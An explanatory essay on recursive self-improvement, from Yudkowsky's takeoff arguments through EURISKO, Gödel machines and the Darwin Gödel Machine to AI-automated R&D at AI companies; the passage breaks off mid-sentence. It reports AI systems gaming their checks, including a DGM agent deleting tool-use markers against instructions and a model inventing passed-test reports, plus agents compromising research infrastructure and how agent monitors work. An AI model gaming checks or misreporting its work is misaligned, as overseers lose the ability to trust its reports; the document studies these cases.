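The compiler doesn't understand what the program is for. It can make a sorting routine run faster, but it can't tell that a different sorting method would be better or that the list doesn't need sorting. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky put compilers at the bottom of a scale of self-improvement. One step up is a program that searches for improvements by brute force and needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains. Above that is an AI that can always see plenty of small improvements but depends on programmers for the big ones that reveal new possibilities. At the top, some of the AI's own improvements make it "smarter" or more creative, so it can see changes it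 couldn't have thought of before.

By 2008 he was calling the missing ingredient "insight", meaning knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He expected the sharpest change when an AI understood how to do AI research the way human researchers do. Such an AI could rewrite a standard AI textbook as well as its own source code. This requires far more than access to code. Rewriting its own code becomes almost incidental, because an AI that could write a better textbook could also design a better AI from scratch.

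One commenter on *Recursion Magic* objected that insights run out too, and that neither people nor computers have a special source of them. The objection has some force, because Yudkowsky explained what insight does but not how to program it or why the supply would last. He had criticized himself for something similar in 2006, when he wrote that calling intelligence "complex" explains no more than calling it magic.

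### Explosion or standstill

The compiler's gains die out, but Yudkowsky thought a capable enough AI's gains would grow out of control. He considered anything in between unlikely, arguing that when a process feeds back into itself, either improvements yield too few further improvements and progress stops, or they yield more than enough and it takes off. A gentle rise would require the difficulty of improving to increase at exactly the right rate. He called this the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

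He supported this with evidence from evolution. Under roughly constant pressure from natural selection, evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet it can do things that no chimpanzee brain can. He concluded that better brain designs had not become harder to find, at least up to the human level. Good had reasoned similarly from apes and babies, and both arguments are equally weak beyond the human level.

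A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* named Phil objected to its keyhole argument. He argued that Yudkowsky had no basis for calling a gradual takeoff unlikely, since he had said nobody could calculate a takeoff's course. Yudkowsky answered that these were different problems, because you can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. He said most possible takeoff speeds are much faster or much slower than human affairs, just as most places in the universe are too hot or too cold to live in.

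Another commenter noted that the equation for the reinvested bond has no keyhole, because the growth rate m can take any value and a small m gives slow exponential growth. This is correct, so the argument has to rest on other grounds. The comparison with temperatures works only if the AI's speed isn't tied to human speed. Phil observed that it is tied, because people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and it would depend on the human economy for parts for some time after that.

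Yudkowsky did allow for slower routes. In a post the next day, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint, he described three courses that his analysis permitted:

- Researchers with limited understanding build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, works out how intelligence operates, and then rises extremely fast.
- Researchers push a mind fairly smoothly up to average human ability, because it can't handle its own redesign. It already uses all the hardware available, or gains little from more.
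- Researchers with a deep understanding build an AI that makes only those changes it can show to be safe. Its insight speeds it up, but the need for precision slows it down.

He thought the second course less likely than the first but could find nothing that ruled it out, and he said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. He did rule out a continuation of it, in which programmers take the AI smoothly past the smartest humans to somewhat superhuman ability without an intelligence explosion. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a December 2008 post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, he also wrote that a "fast" rise would take weeks or hours, not years or decades. Events could contradict either prediction.

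### Revisions, and Bostrom's version

By 2006, Yudkowsky had revised parts of the 2002 paper. He no longer called the growth of human culture "exponential", only "accelerating", and he was not sure that the evolution of human ancestors had even accelerated. He also wanted to weaken his central claim from saying that a seed AI *is* a strongly self-improving process to saying that it should be possible to build some kinds of minds that are. He still defended the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement.

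In the same message, he summarized Good's concept of an intelligence explosion as "The AI improves itself." Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter cites Good's paper for the idea of recursive self-improvement, then describes an AI that rewrites its own cognitive functions. Readers who met Good through these texts could easily think the self-rewriting program was his idea. Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* moved back toward Good's wording. It refers to "smarter agencies producing even smarter agencies", which covers building successors as well as self-modification.

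The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought seed AI to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared it with Turing's proposal to build a machine with the mind of a child and educate it. Unlike Turing's machine, which would mostly add knowledge to a fixed design, Bostrom's seed AI could improve its own design. At first it would do this mainly through trial and error, by acquiring information or with help from its programmers. Later it would understand its workings well enough to engineer new algorithms. Bostrom treated seed AI as one of several ways to reach superintelligence, another being the simulation of human brains, and did not assume that the rise to superintelligence would be fast.

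| Account | What changes | Ability needed for the rise to begin | Who does the work | How long the rise takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky (1966) | The program and its model of itself | A rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving | People, then the program | "Rapid" |
| Vinge (1993) | Computers, networks or human minds | Greater than human | People, then the greater intelligence | Perhaps days or months |
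| Yudkowsky (2002) | Skills, algorithms and source code | Some general intelligence, amount unknown | Mostly programmers, then the AI | Unknown |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Thinking algorithms, with more hardware | Enough to do AI research, for the fastest part | Programmers, then the AI | Weeks or hours |
| Bostrom (2014) | The AI's architecture | Enough to drive most of its own improvement | Programmers and trial and error, then the AI | Minutes to days if fast, months or years if moderate, decades or more if slow |

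By the time Yampolskiy surveyed the subject in 2015, he could treat recursive self-improvement as a property of software.

### Code or learned data?

A reader called luzr had questioned that assumption in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*. He suspected that a working AI's code would be fairly short and that people would already have optimized it well, so the AI would gain little from tuning it. The mind itself would consist mostly of a "vast amount" of numerical coefficients and connections produced by a learning process. The AI might have very little ability to reorganize this network, because the network's complexity would grow faster than the AI's ability to understand it.

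luzr didn't think this ruled out a fast takeoff, since an AI could still build a better AI. He only doubted that the "self" part would work. Another commenter answered that building a new AI and improving oneself come to nearly the same thing, because if an AI can write a better AI, it doesn't matter whether it calls the result "self". That is a fair reply about how capable AI might eventually become, but a successor that has to be trained takes longer to arrive than an edit to source code.

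## What happened when researchers built programs that rewrite themselves?

Several research groups have built programs that edit their own code, and a few have built models that change their own weights. Their results are relevant to luzr's doubt about the "self" part of self-improvement. Most of these programs got better at some task, but that doesn't show they got better at improving themselves.

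Suppose a coding agent solves 20% of a set of programming tasks, edits itself many times, and then solves 50%. It is now better at programming, but to find out whether it is also better at improving programs, researchers would have to give the old and new versions the same program to improve, on the same budget, and compare the results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of self-improvement claims, calls this a same-start comparison. It also notes that an agent's own score can diverge from the scores of the agents it goes on to produce. An intelligence explosion requires a growing ability to make improvements, but most experiments have measured task scores.

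### EURISKO

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that explored mathematics using many heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM used some heuristics to find promising topics and experiments, and others to evaluate how useful and interesting its discoveries were. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's eventual limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. The seemingly simple remedy was to let the program explore heuristics the same way it explored mathematics.

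Lenat's *EURISKO* describes the program of that name, which stored each concept as a kind of box with labeled slots. The journalist George Johnson gives the example of an energy gun in a space-battle game. Its slots recorded that it was both an offensive and a defensive weapon, and pointed to another box for its firing range. Heuristics were also stored as boxes, so one heuristic could alter another or even itself. Lenat used EURISKO to help design a fleet for the game, and the fleet won a national tournament in 1981.

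EURISKO scored each heuristic's worth, based partly on the discoveries it had contributed to. One new heuristic rose almost to the top score without discovering anything. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this hard to prevent, because heuristics that could change any of the code could also change any safeguard he wrote. He eventually made a small part of the program that the heuristics could not change.

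In their 1984 reassessment, Lenat and Brown also attributed AM's success in mathematics to Lisp, the programming language in which it represented concepts as short pieces of code. Lisp was close enough to mathematics that a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. It was not a natural fit for heuristics, and small changes to their code almost always made them useless. Dividing heuristics into slots helped, because changing a single slot was more likely to produce a meaningful heuristic.

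EURISKO's ability to improve its heuristics depended heavily on a format Lenat had designed for them. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

### The Gödel machine

EURISKO evaluated changes by a score that its own rules could corrupt. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter test. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is useful.

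According to Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007), the machine starts with a formal goal, such as the total reward it can expect in the future, and axioms that describe its hardware, its original software and whatever its designers know about its environment. A proof searcher then goes through pairs of one program and one possible proof until it finds a valid proof that running the program would serve the goal better.

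The proof also has to show that the machine would not do better by continuing to search. Otherwise it might accept a slightly useful rewrite that ruled out a much better one. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine accepts is the best possible given its goal and axioms. Unlike EURISKO, the machine needs no protected code, because it can replace even the proof searcher if it can prove this would help.

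Almost no interesting change comes with a proof that it will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The effect of even this apparently helpful tool depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need axioms from which it could derive how a network with billions of weights will behave on tasks it has never seen, and nobody knows how to write such axioms.

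In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber argued that if there is no provably useful way to rewrite the machine's software, people won't find one either. That may be true of provable improvements, but engineers often make useful changes without being able to prove they will help. Safety researchers later studied proofs about self-modification, while most people who wanted a working system tested each change instead. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible versions of such systems to the arrival of powerful language-model agents.

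### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a simple "seed improver". This is a short program that takes another program and a measure of its quality, asks a language model for better versions, and keeps the best. The experimenters then give the improver its own code to improve. In their notation,

I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, L)

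Here I<sub>t</sub> is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, whose weights never change, and û measures how much an improver raises the quality of solutions to other tasks. The system therefore selects improvers for how well they improve solutions, which few later systems do. But it assumes that an improver good at improving other programs will also be good at improving itself.

The outcome depended on the model. According to the summary in *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with OpenAI's GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* lists GPT-3.5 and Mixtral among the weaker models that gained nothing from the self-improved improver.

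This fits Yudkowsky's 2002 view that a program needs a good deal of intelligence before it can usefully rewrite itself. However, the intelligence here came from a model that people had trained, and the improver could not increase it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A team from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the best-known attempt at a coding agent that rewrites itself. The DGM searches for better versions of the agent that does the programming, while systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve search for better programs of other kinds.

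It began with a single agent, a basic scaffold around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent could run commands and edit files, but its editing tool could only show or replace a whole file at once. The DGM then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at the start holds only the original one.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
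3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent depends on its score, α, and the number of working children it already has, n. The DGM gives each agent a weight of

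w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

and picks agents in proportion to their weights. For example, an agent that scores 50% and has no children is about ten times as likely to be picked as a childless agent that scores 20%. After nine working children, its advantage is almost gone. This leads the DGM to try out neglected agents, which is useful because a change that lowers the score at first may make a better change possible later. On the way to the best agent, the score dropped below the parent's at two points, and later descendants outperformed every earlier agent in the line.

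Each agent could change all of its own code, including its tools, its prompts and its approach to tasks. The model's weights, the tests, the archive, the rule for picking parents and the instructions that o1 followed stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues noted that an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but left this for future work because training is expensive.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

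The team tested its agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. That was about level with the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced, but closed-source agents still did better.

On Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini model did the tasks, the best agent scored 38.0% on the sample that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, up from 14.2%. When a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, that score is partly due to luck. The SWE-bench figure also comes from a sample, so it may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

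The useful changes were ordinary engineering improvements that a human programmer might also have made. Agents became able to view a few lines of a file and to replace one piece of text without rewriting everything around it. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These changes are far from the deep insights into intelligence that Yudkowsky had in mind. Some of them also use more computing power. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the better agents cost more to run than the original, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

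To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team ran versions with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

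In the version where the original agent makes every change, the agents it builds can improve while it stays the same. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain, so most of the improvement didn't require a better improver. The archive mattered more, because the system made almost no progress without it.

The remaining 11 points are some evidence that better agents made better changes to themselves. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. But the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The archives of the different versions also diverged, so later agents were not improving the same programs. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* similarly argues that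 such comparisons test whether letting the improver change is worthwhile, not whether the improver got better.

### Do the gains carry over?

Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent on other models without changing it further. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The new tools and procedures helped even models that had not been used to design them.

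The results on Polyglot were much weaker. The improved agent raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. The team took this as evidence that the gains generalize, but a gain of about one point could easily be noise. Choosing a different model helped slightly more than 80 rounds of rewriting the scaffold. On the full benchmark, the original agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the self-improved agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini.

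Gains also carried over between benchmarks, though unevenly. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot beat the original by only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. An agent that evolved only on Python exercises also did well in other programming languages.

### Gaming the test

In a separate experiment, the team tried to use the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result, such as a report that all the tests had passed when it had not run any. The team's checking code inserted markers whenever the agent actually used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had made up the tool use.

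After 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 and had made real progress on the problem. Another had a perfect score after only two modifications in its line, but it had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker had nothing to detect. The team had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible.

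Lenat had the same problem with the heuristic that assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. It also makes Minsky's condition, that a self-improving program must be able to recognize an improvement, harder to meet in practice, because a program that can rewrite the evidence can raise its score without improving. In the main coding runs, the team inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this, even though o1 could see the hidden tests when it proposed improvements.

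### A model that changes its own weights

None of these systems changed the weights of the underlying model. New tools can still help such a system. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* gives an example in which a script that removes random failures from tests lets an agent check repairs it previously couldn't judge. But if there is a limit to what scaffold changes can achieve, as that paper argues, unlimited gains would require changes to the weights or the network's design.

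Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that changes its own weights. Given a new document, the model writes a "self-edit", which can restate the information in different forms and choose training settings. An ordinary training procedure then uses the self-edit to adjust the weights. The researchers test the updated model and use its performance as a reward, so the model learns to write more effective self-edits.

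SEAL trains the model to improve itself directly, whereas the DGM only assumes that this skill comes with skill at coding. Still, the model has limited control over its own training. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains, a self-edit could in principle be any program for updating the system, but SEAL limits it to training data and settings, which a fixed method applies. People choose that method and the tests used to evaluate the model.

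Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on absorbing new facts and learning from a few examples, and called it "a promising step". Repeated training of this kind can also overwrite what a network learned earlier, a risk that scaffold edits don't carry.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems reached higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench, and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine on a sample of the same size. But the systems run on different models, and the Mendel result used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is much newer than the DGM's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from better methods of self-improvement.

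The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses the gap between how well an agent performs tasks and how well it produces better agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the system evaluates an agent by the combined results of all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score but excellent descendants is therefore a better choice of parent than a high scorer whose changes don't lead to better agents. The system's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate it from the descendants it has already produced and tested.

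The DGM based each change on one failed attempt. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compares an agent's attempts at several tasks, or looks at how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task. This should help it tell a general weakness from a single mistake.

Much of this machinery may be unnecessary. *Dalek* cites an experiment in which automatic changes to scaffolds did not consistently beat giving a model more computing power for each answer when both methods had the same budget. The changes also carried over poorly to new tasks.

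### Did better agents become better improvers?

The DGM relied on the idea that an agent that codes well will also be good at modifying itself, because both involve editing code. The same reasoning wouldn't work for an agent that writes poetry. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), based on work done at Meta, therefore combined the part of a program that does a task with the part that makes improvements. A hyperagent can edit both, including the instructions it follows to look for improvements.

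The researchers tried the self-modifying system on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. Median accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from zero to 71%, though it started at zero only because the original agent failed to give its answers in the right format. When the original improver made every change, the median stayed at zero. A version of the DGM that people had adapted by hand to each task reached 59%, which was not significantly different from 71% statistically. Self-modification seems to have replaced the human work of adapting the system, but did not clearly do better.

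The experiment also included a test of improving skill itself. The researchers froze an improver, gave it a starting agent and let it produce new agents for 50 rounds. They then recorded how much better the best one was than the starting agent. The task was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, which none of the systems had worked on before. The results were:

- The original improver achieved a median gain of zero.
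- Improvers from the hand-adapted DGM runs also achieved zero.
- Improvers from earlier hyperagent runs achieved 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To check where the gain came from, the researchers combined an experienced improver with the original task agent, and the gain was still 0.62. When they combined the original improver with an experienced task agent, the gain was only 0.10. This is very close to a same-start comparison, and it is good evidence that the program had become better at improving agents. The program had added code to track which changes worked, and a memory for its conclusions. In one note it recorded that a change had made the agent accept 94% of papers, and in the next it proposed clear criteria for rejection.

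The original improver was easy to beat, though, since in a typical run it couldn't fix the format of the answers in 50 rounds. The advantage also nearly disappeared when hyperagents could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, which was not a statistically significant difference. The experience may have given them a head start, but in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

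In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AIDE² against a much stronger human design. They applied it to an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models and writing algorithms. They work at Weco AI, which makes such agents. Every version of the agent had the same amount of money to spend on each task, so it could not raise its score just by using more computing power. AIDE² kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score on data that the agent had not seen.

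In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. It now kept several approaches going at once and gave the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. On two of the benchmarks, the summaries made its prompts about fifty times shorter, so the same money could pay for more attempts.

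The final agent also cheated less than the original. The researchers had agents speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, then put the code into real training programs to see whether the speedup lasted. By this measure, the original agent gamed the test in 55% of 38 cases, and the final one in 32%. AIDE² repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have exploited instead. This shows that self-rewriting programs don't inevitably learn to cheat, although the researchers could not tell which rewrites had caused the drop.

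But the engineers' agent made all seven of these improvements, not the improved agents themselves. Throughout the main run, it wrote the changes using a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.7) than the agents it was editing (Gemini 3 Flash). Each accepted version became the next program for it to edit. The result shows that an AI system can do a good job of improving a research agent, but the improved agents were not yet doing that work themselves.

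Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they called an "ignition test", in which the best agent from the first half of the run took over making the changes. They compared it with the engineers' agent in three runs each, with both improving the same starting program for 50 rounds. The improved agent reached an average score of 0.780 and the engineers' agent 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the other, so it may have been faster. But the individual runs varied too much to tell, and the researchers considered it too expensive to do enough runs to find out.

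## Which parts of building a new AI model does AI now do?

The programs in those experiments mostly rewrote their own scaffolds. AI companies, by contrast, have begun to automate successor-building, in which current models help to make later ones. At almost every stage of building a model, people still choose the problem and decide what counts as a solution, but AI does a growing share of the work in between.

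Much of the work AI does in building new models is hard to see from outside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mainly benchmark scores, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research and development (R&D). The most direct evidence comes from the companies, which have an interest in how it looks. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account of its own progress, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

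### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses the nonprofit Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

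Anthropic classified 26% of its AI R&D work in August as led by AI, up from less than 1% in February. It classified more than 90% as either led by AI or done in collaboration with AI. It classified none as AL5, the level at which AI would also identify the problem, work out what needed doing, and deploy the solution.

"Leads" therefore means less than in ordinary speech, since a person who leads a project usually has a say in its goals. If an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and Claude does most of the work, that would presumably count as leading.

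These figures are self-reported. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and it noted that its own models made the ratings. Shares of the work also don't show how important each task is. For example, deciding which model to train next may take a few people an afternoon, but a bad decision could waste months of computing time.

### Research ideas

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that AI does little of the planning. The company sorted the text its coding agents produced into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The phases come from a task list that Epoch AI drew up because the standard American database of occupations describes research jobs too vaguely to track their automation. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their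 output.

This measure somewhat understates planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. But it fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the company's research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Researchers also make many smaller decisions about what to try next, and Anthropic tested Claude on these. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track, all from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

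The judge preferred the next move suggested by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to the researcher's 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, the figure was 64%. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better, so a score above 50% doesn't mean the model has better judgment than the researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

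Anthropic ran this second test to check whether the Claude judge was biased, and the low score suggests the judge didn't simply favor other Claude models. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models faced the same moments. But the rise amounts to only about 17 extra wins, so some of it could be luck. The comparison also concerns the next step in an investigation that a person had already decided to pursue.

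### Data and feedback

AI started helping with training data well before it could work as an agent. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* pointed to two examples from 2022. In one, a language model judged answers against principles that people had written, which replaced some human ratings. In the other, a model wrote out its reasoning on questions for which people had supplied the correct answers, and its developers trained it on the reasoning that had led to those answers.

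More recently, AI has helped run the later stages of training, but the public evidence is thin. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks by helping train a smaller model, Luna, after Luna's main training run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found no mention of this in OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document in which a company describes a model and its safety tests.

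### Code and troubleshooting

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Engineers increasingly give Claude a goal and let it choose the method. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that was causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix.

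Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Another Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude had clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. Monthly changes in the mix of tasks can also shift the figure.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that handles clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, which show that the system still needs a good deal of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which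 tasks had succeeded.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. This figure measures only how long the agents ran, and an agent can spend eight hours on an approach that doesn't work. More practical evidence comes from the company's internal help channel, where researchers now post fewer requests for technical support. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance fall this year, and one team has ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

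### Chips and low-level programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a clear case of AI improving the process that trains its own successors. It searches for better versions of a program by trial and selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts as a language model that varies the more successful programs and an evaluator that scores the results. A search goes roughly like this:

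1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple program to start from, and an evaluator.
2. The language model reads some of the better programs found so far and proposes changes to them.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct programs go into a database, and the search returns to the second step.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to code for Google's own AI chips, adds that the search deliberately keeps a variety of programs, including ones of different lengths and complexity. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive for a similar purpose.

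According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system has worked on data center scheduling, circuit design, compiler-generated code and matrix multiplication kernels, the small, low-level programs that do the arithmetic in training. The company reported in 2025 that the system had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the training of Gemini, the family of models that powers AlphaEvolve. The kernels ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%.

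These are the company's own figures, but measurements of time are harder to game than an AI judge's scores. They describe a weak feedback loop in which Gemini helps to train later versions of Gemini. A 1% saving in training time leaves the next model barely better at finding further savings, much as each gain in Yudkowsky's self-compiling compiler led to a far smaller one.

The evaluator is also easier to write for this problem than for most others, because it only has to check that a kernel gives the right answer and measure how long it takes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining what they asked for. They often discovered hidden constraints only after seeing the results of early experiments.

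### Running experiments

Claude also does best at experiments when someone has fixed the goal and the measure of success. In one such test by Anthropic, it made a small training program run about 52 times faster. In a project published in April 2026, Anthropic gave agents more freedom and asked them to find out how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. People will face the same problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

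The project measured a method's success by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would have closed half the gap.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings. They used about $18,000 of computing and worked for a total of 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people working normal hours put in over a week.

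Anthropic wrote that setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". That role was large, since it included choosing the problem and creating the score used to measure the agents' progress. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Some of what the agents found may have worked only in the setting where they found it.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and agents now spend more of their time monitoring runs. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

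### Evaluation and review

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People still review code too, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck because there is now so much code.

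Automated systems also monitor the agents that do the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines records of what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of these.

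Those numbers measure how little of the agents' work people look at, but not how many harmful or mistaken actions both systems missed. Anthropic's heavy use of Claude to judge Claude has a similar weakness, because a judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges.

People still decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it intended to release.

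### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. If AI could do this work, safety research might keep up with rapidly improving models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI could reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong). Two of the three researchers were working at Anthropic or in its fellowship program.

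The automated researchers were agents running Claude Opus 4.8. After other agents had surveyed the literature, five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent used the method to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours.

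The score for each benchmark was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

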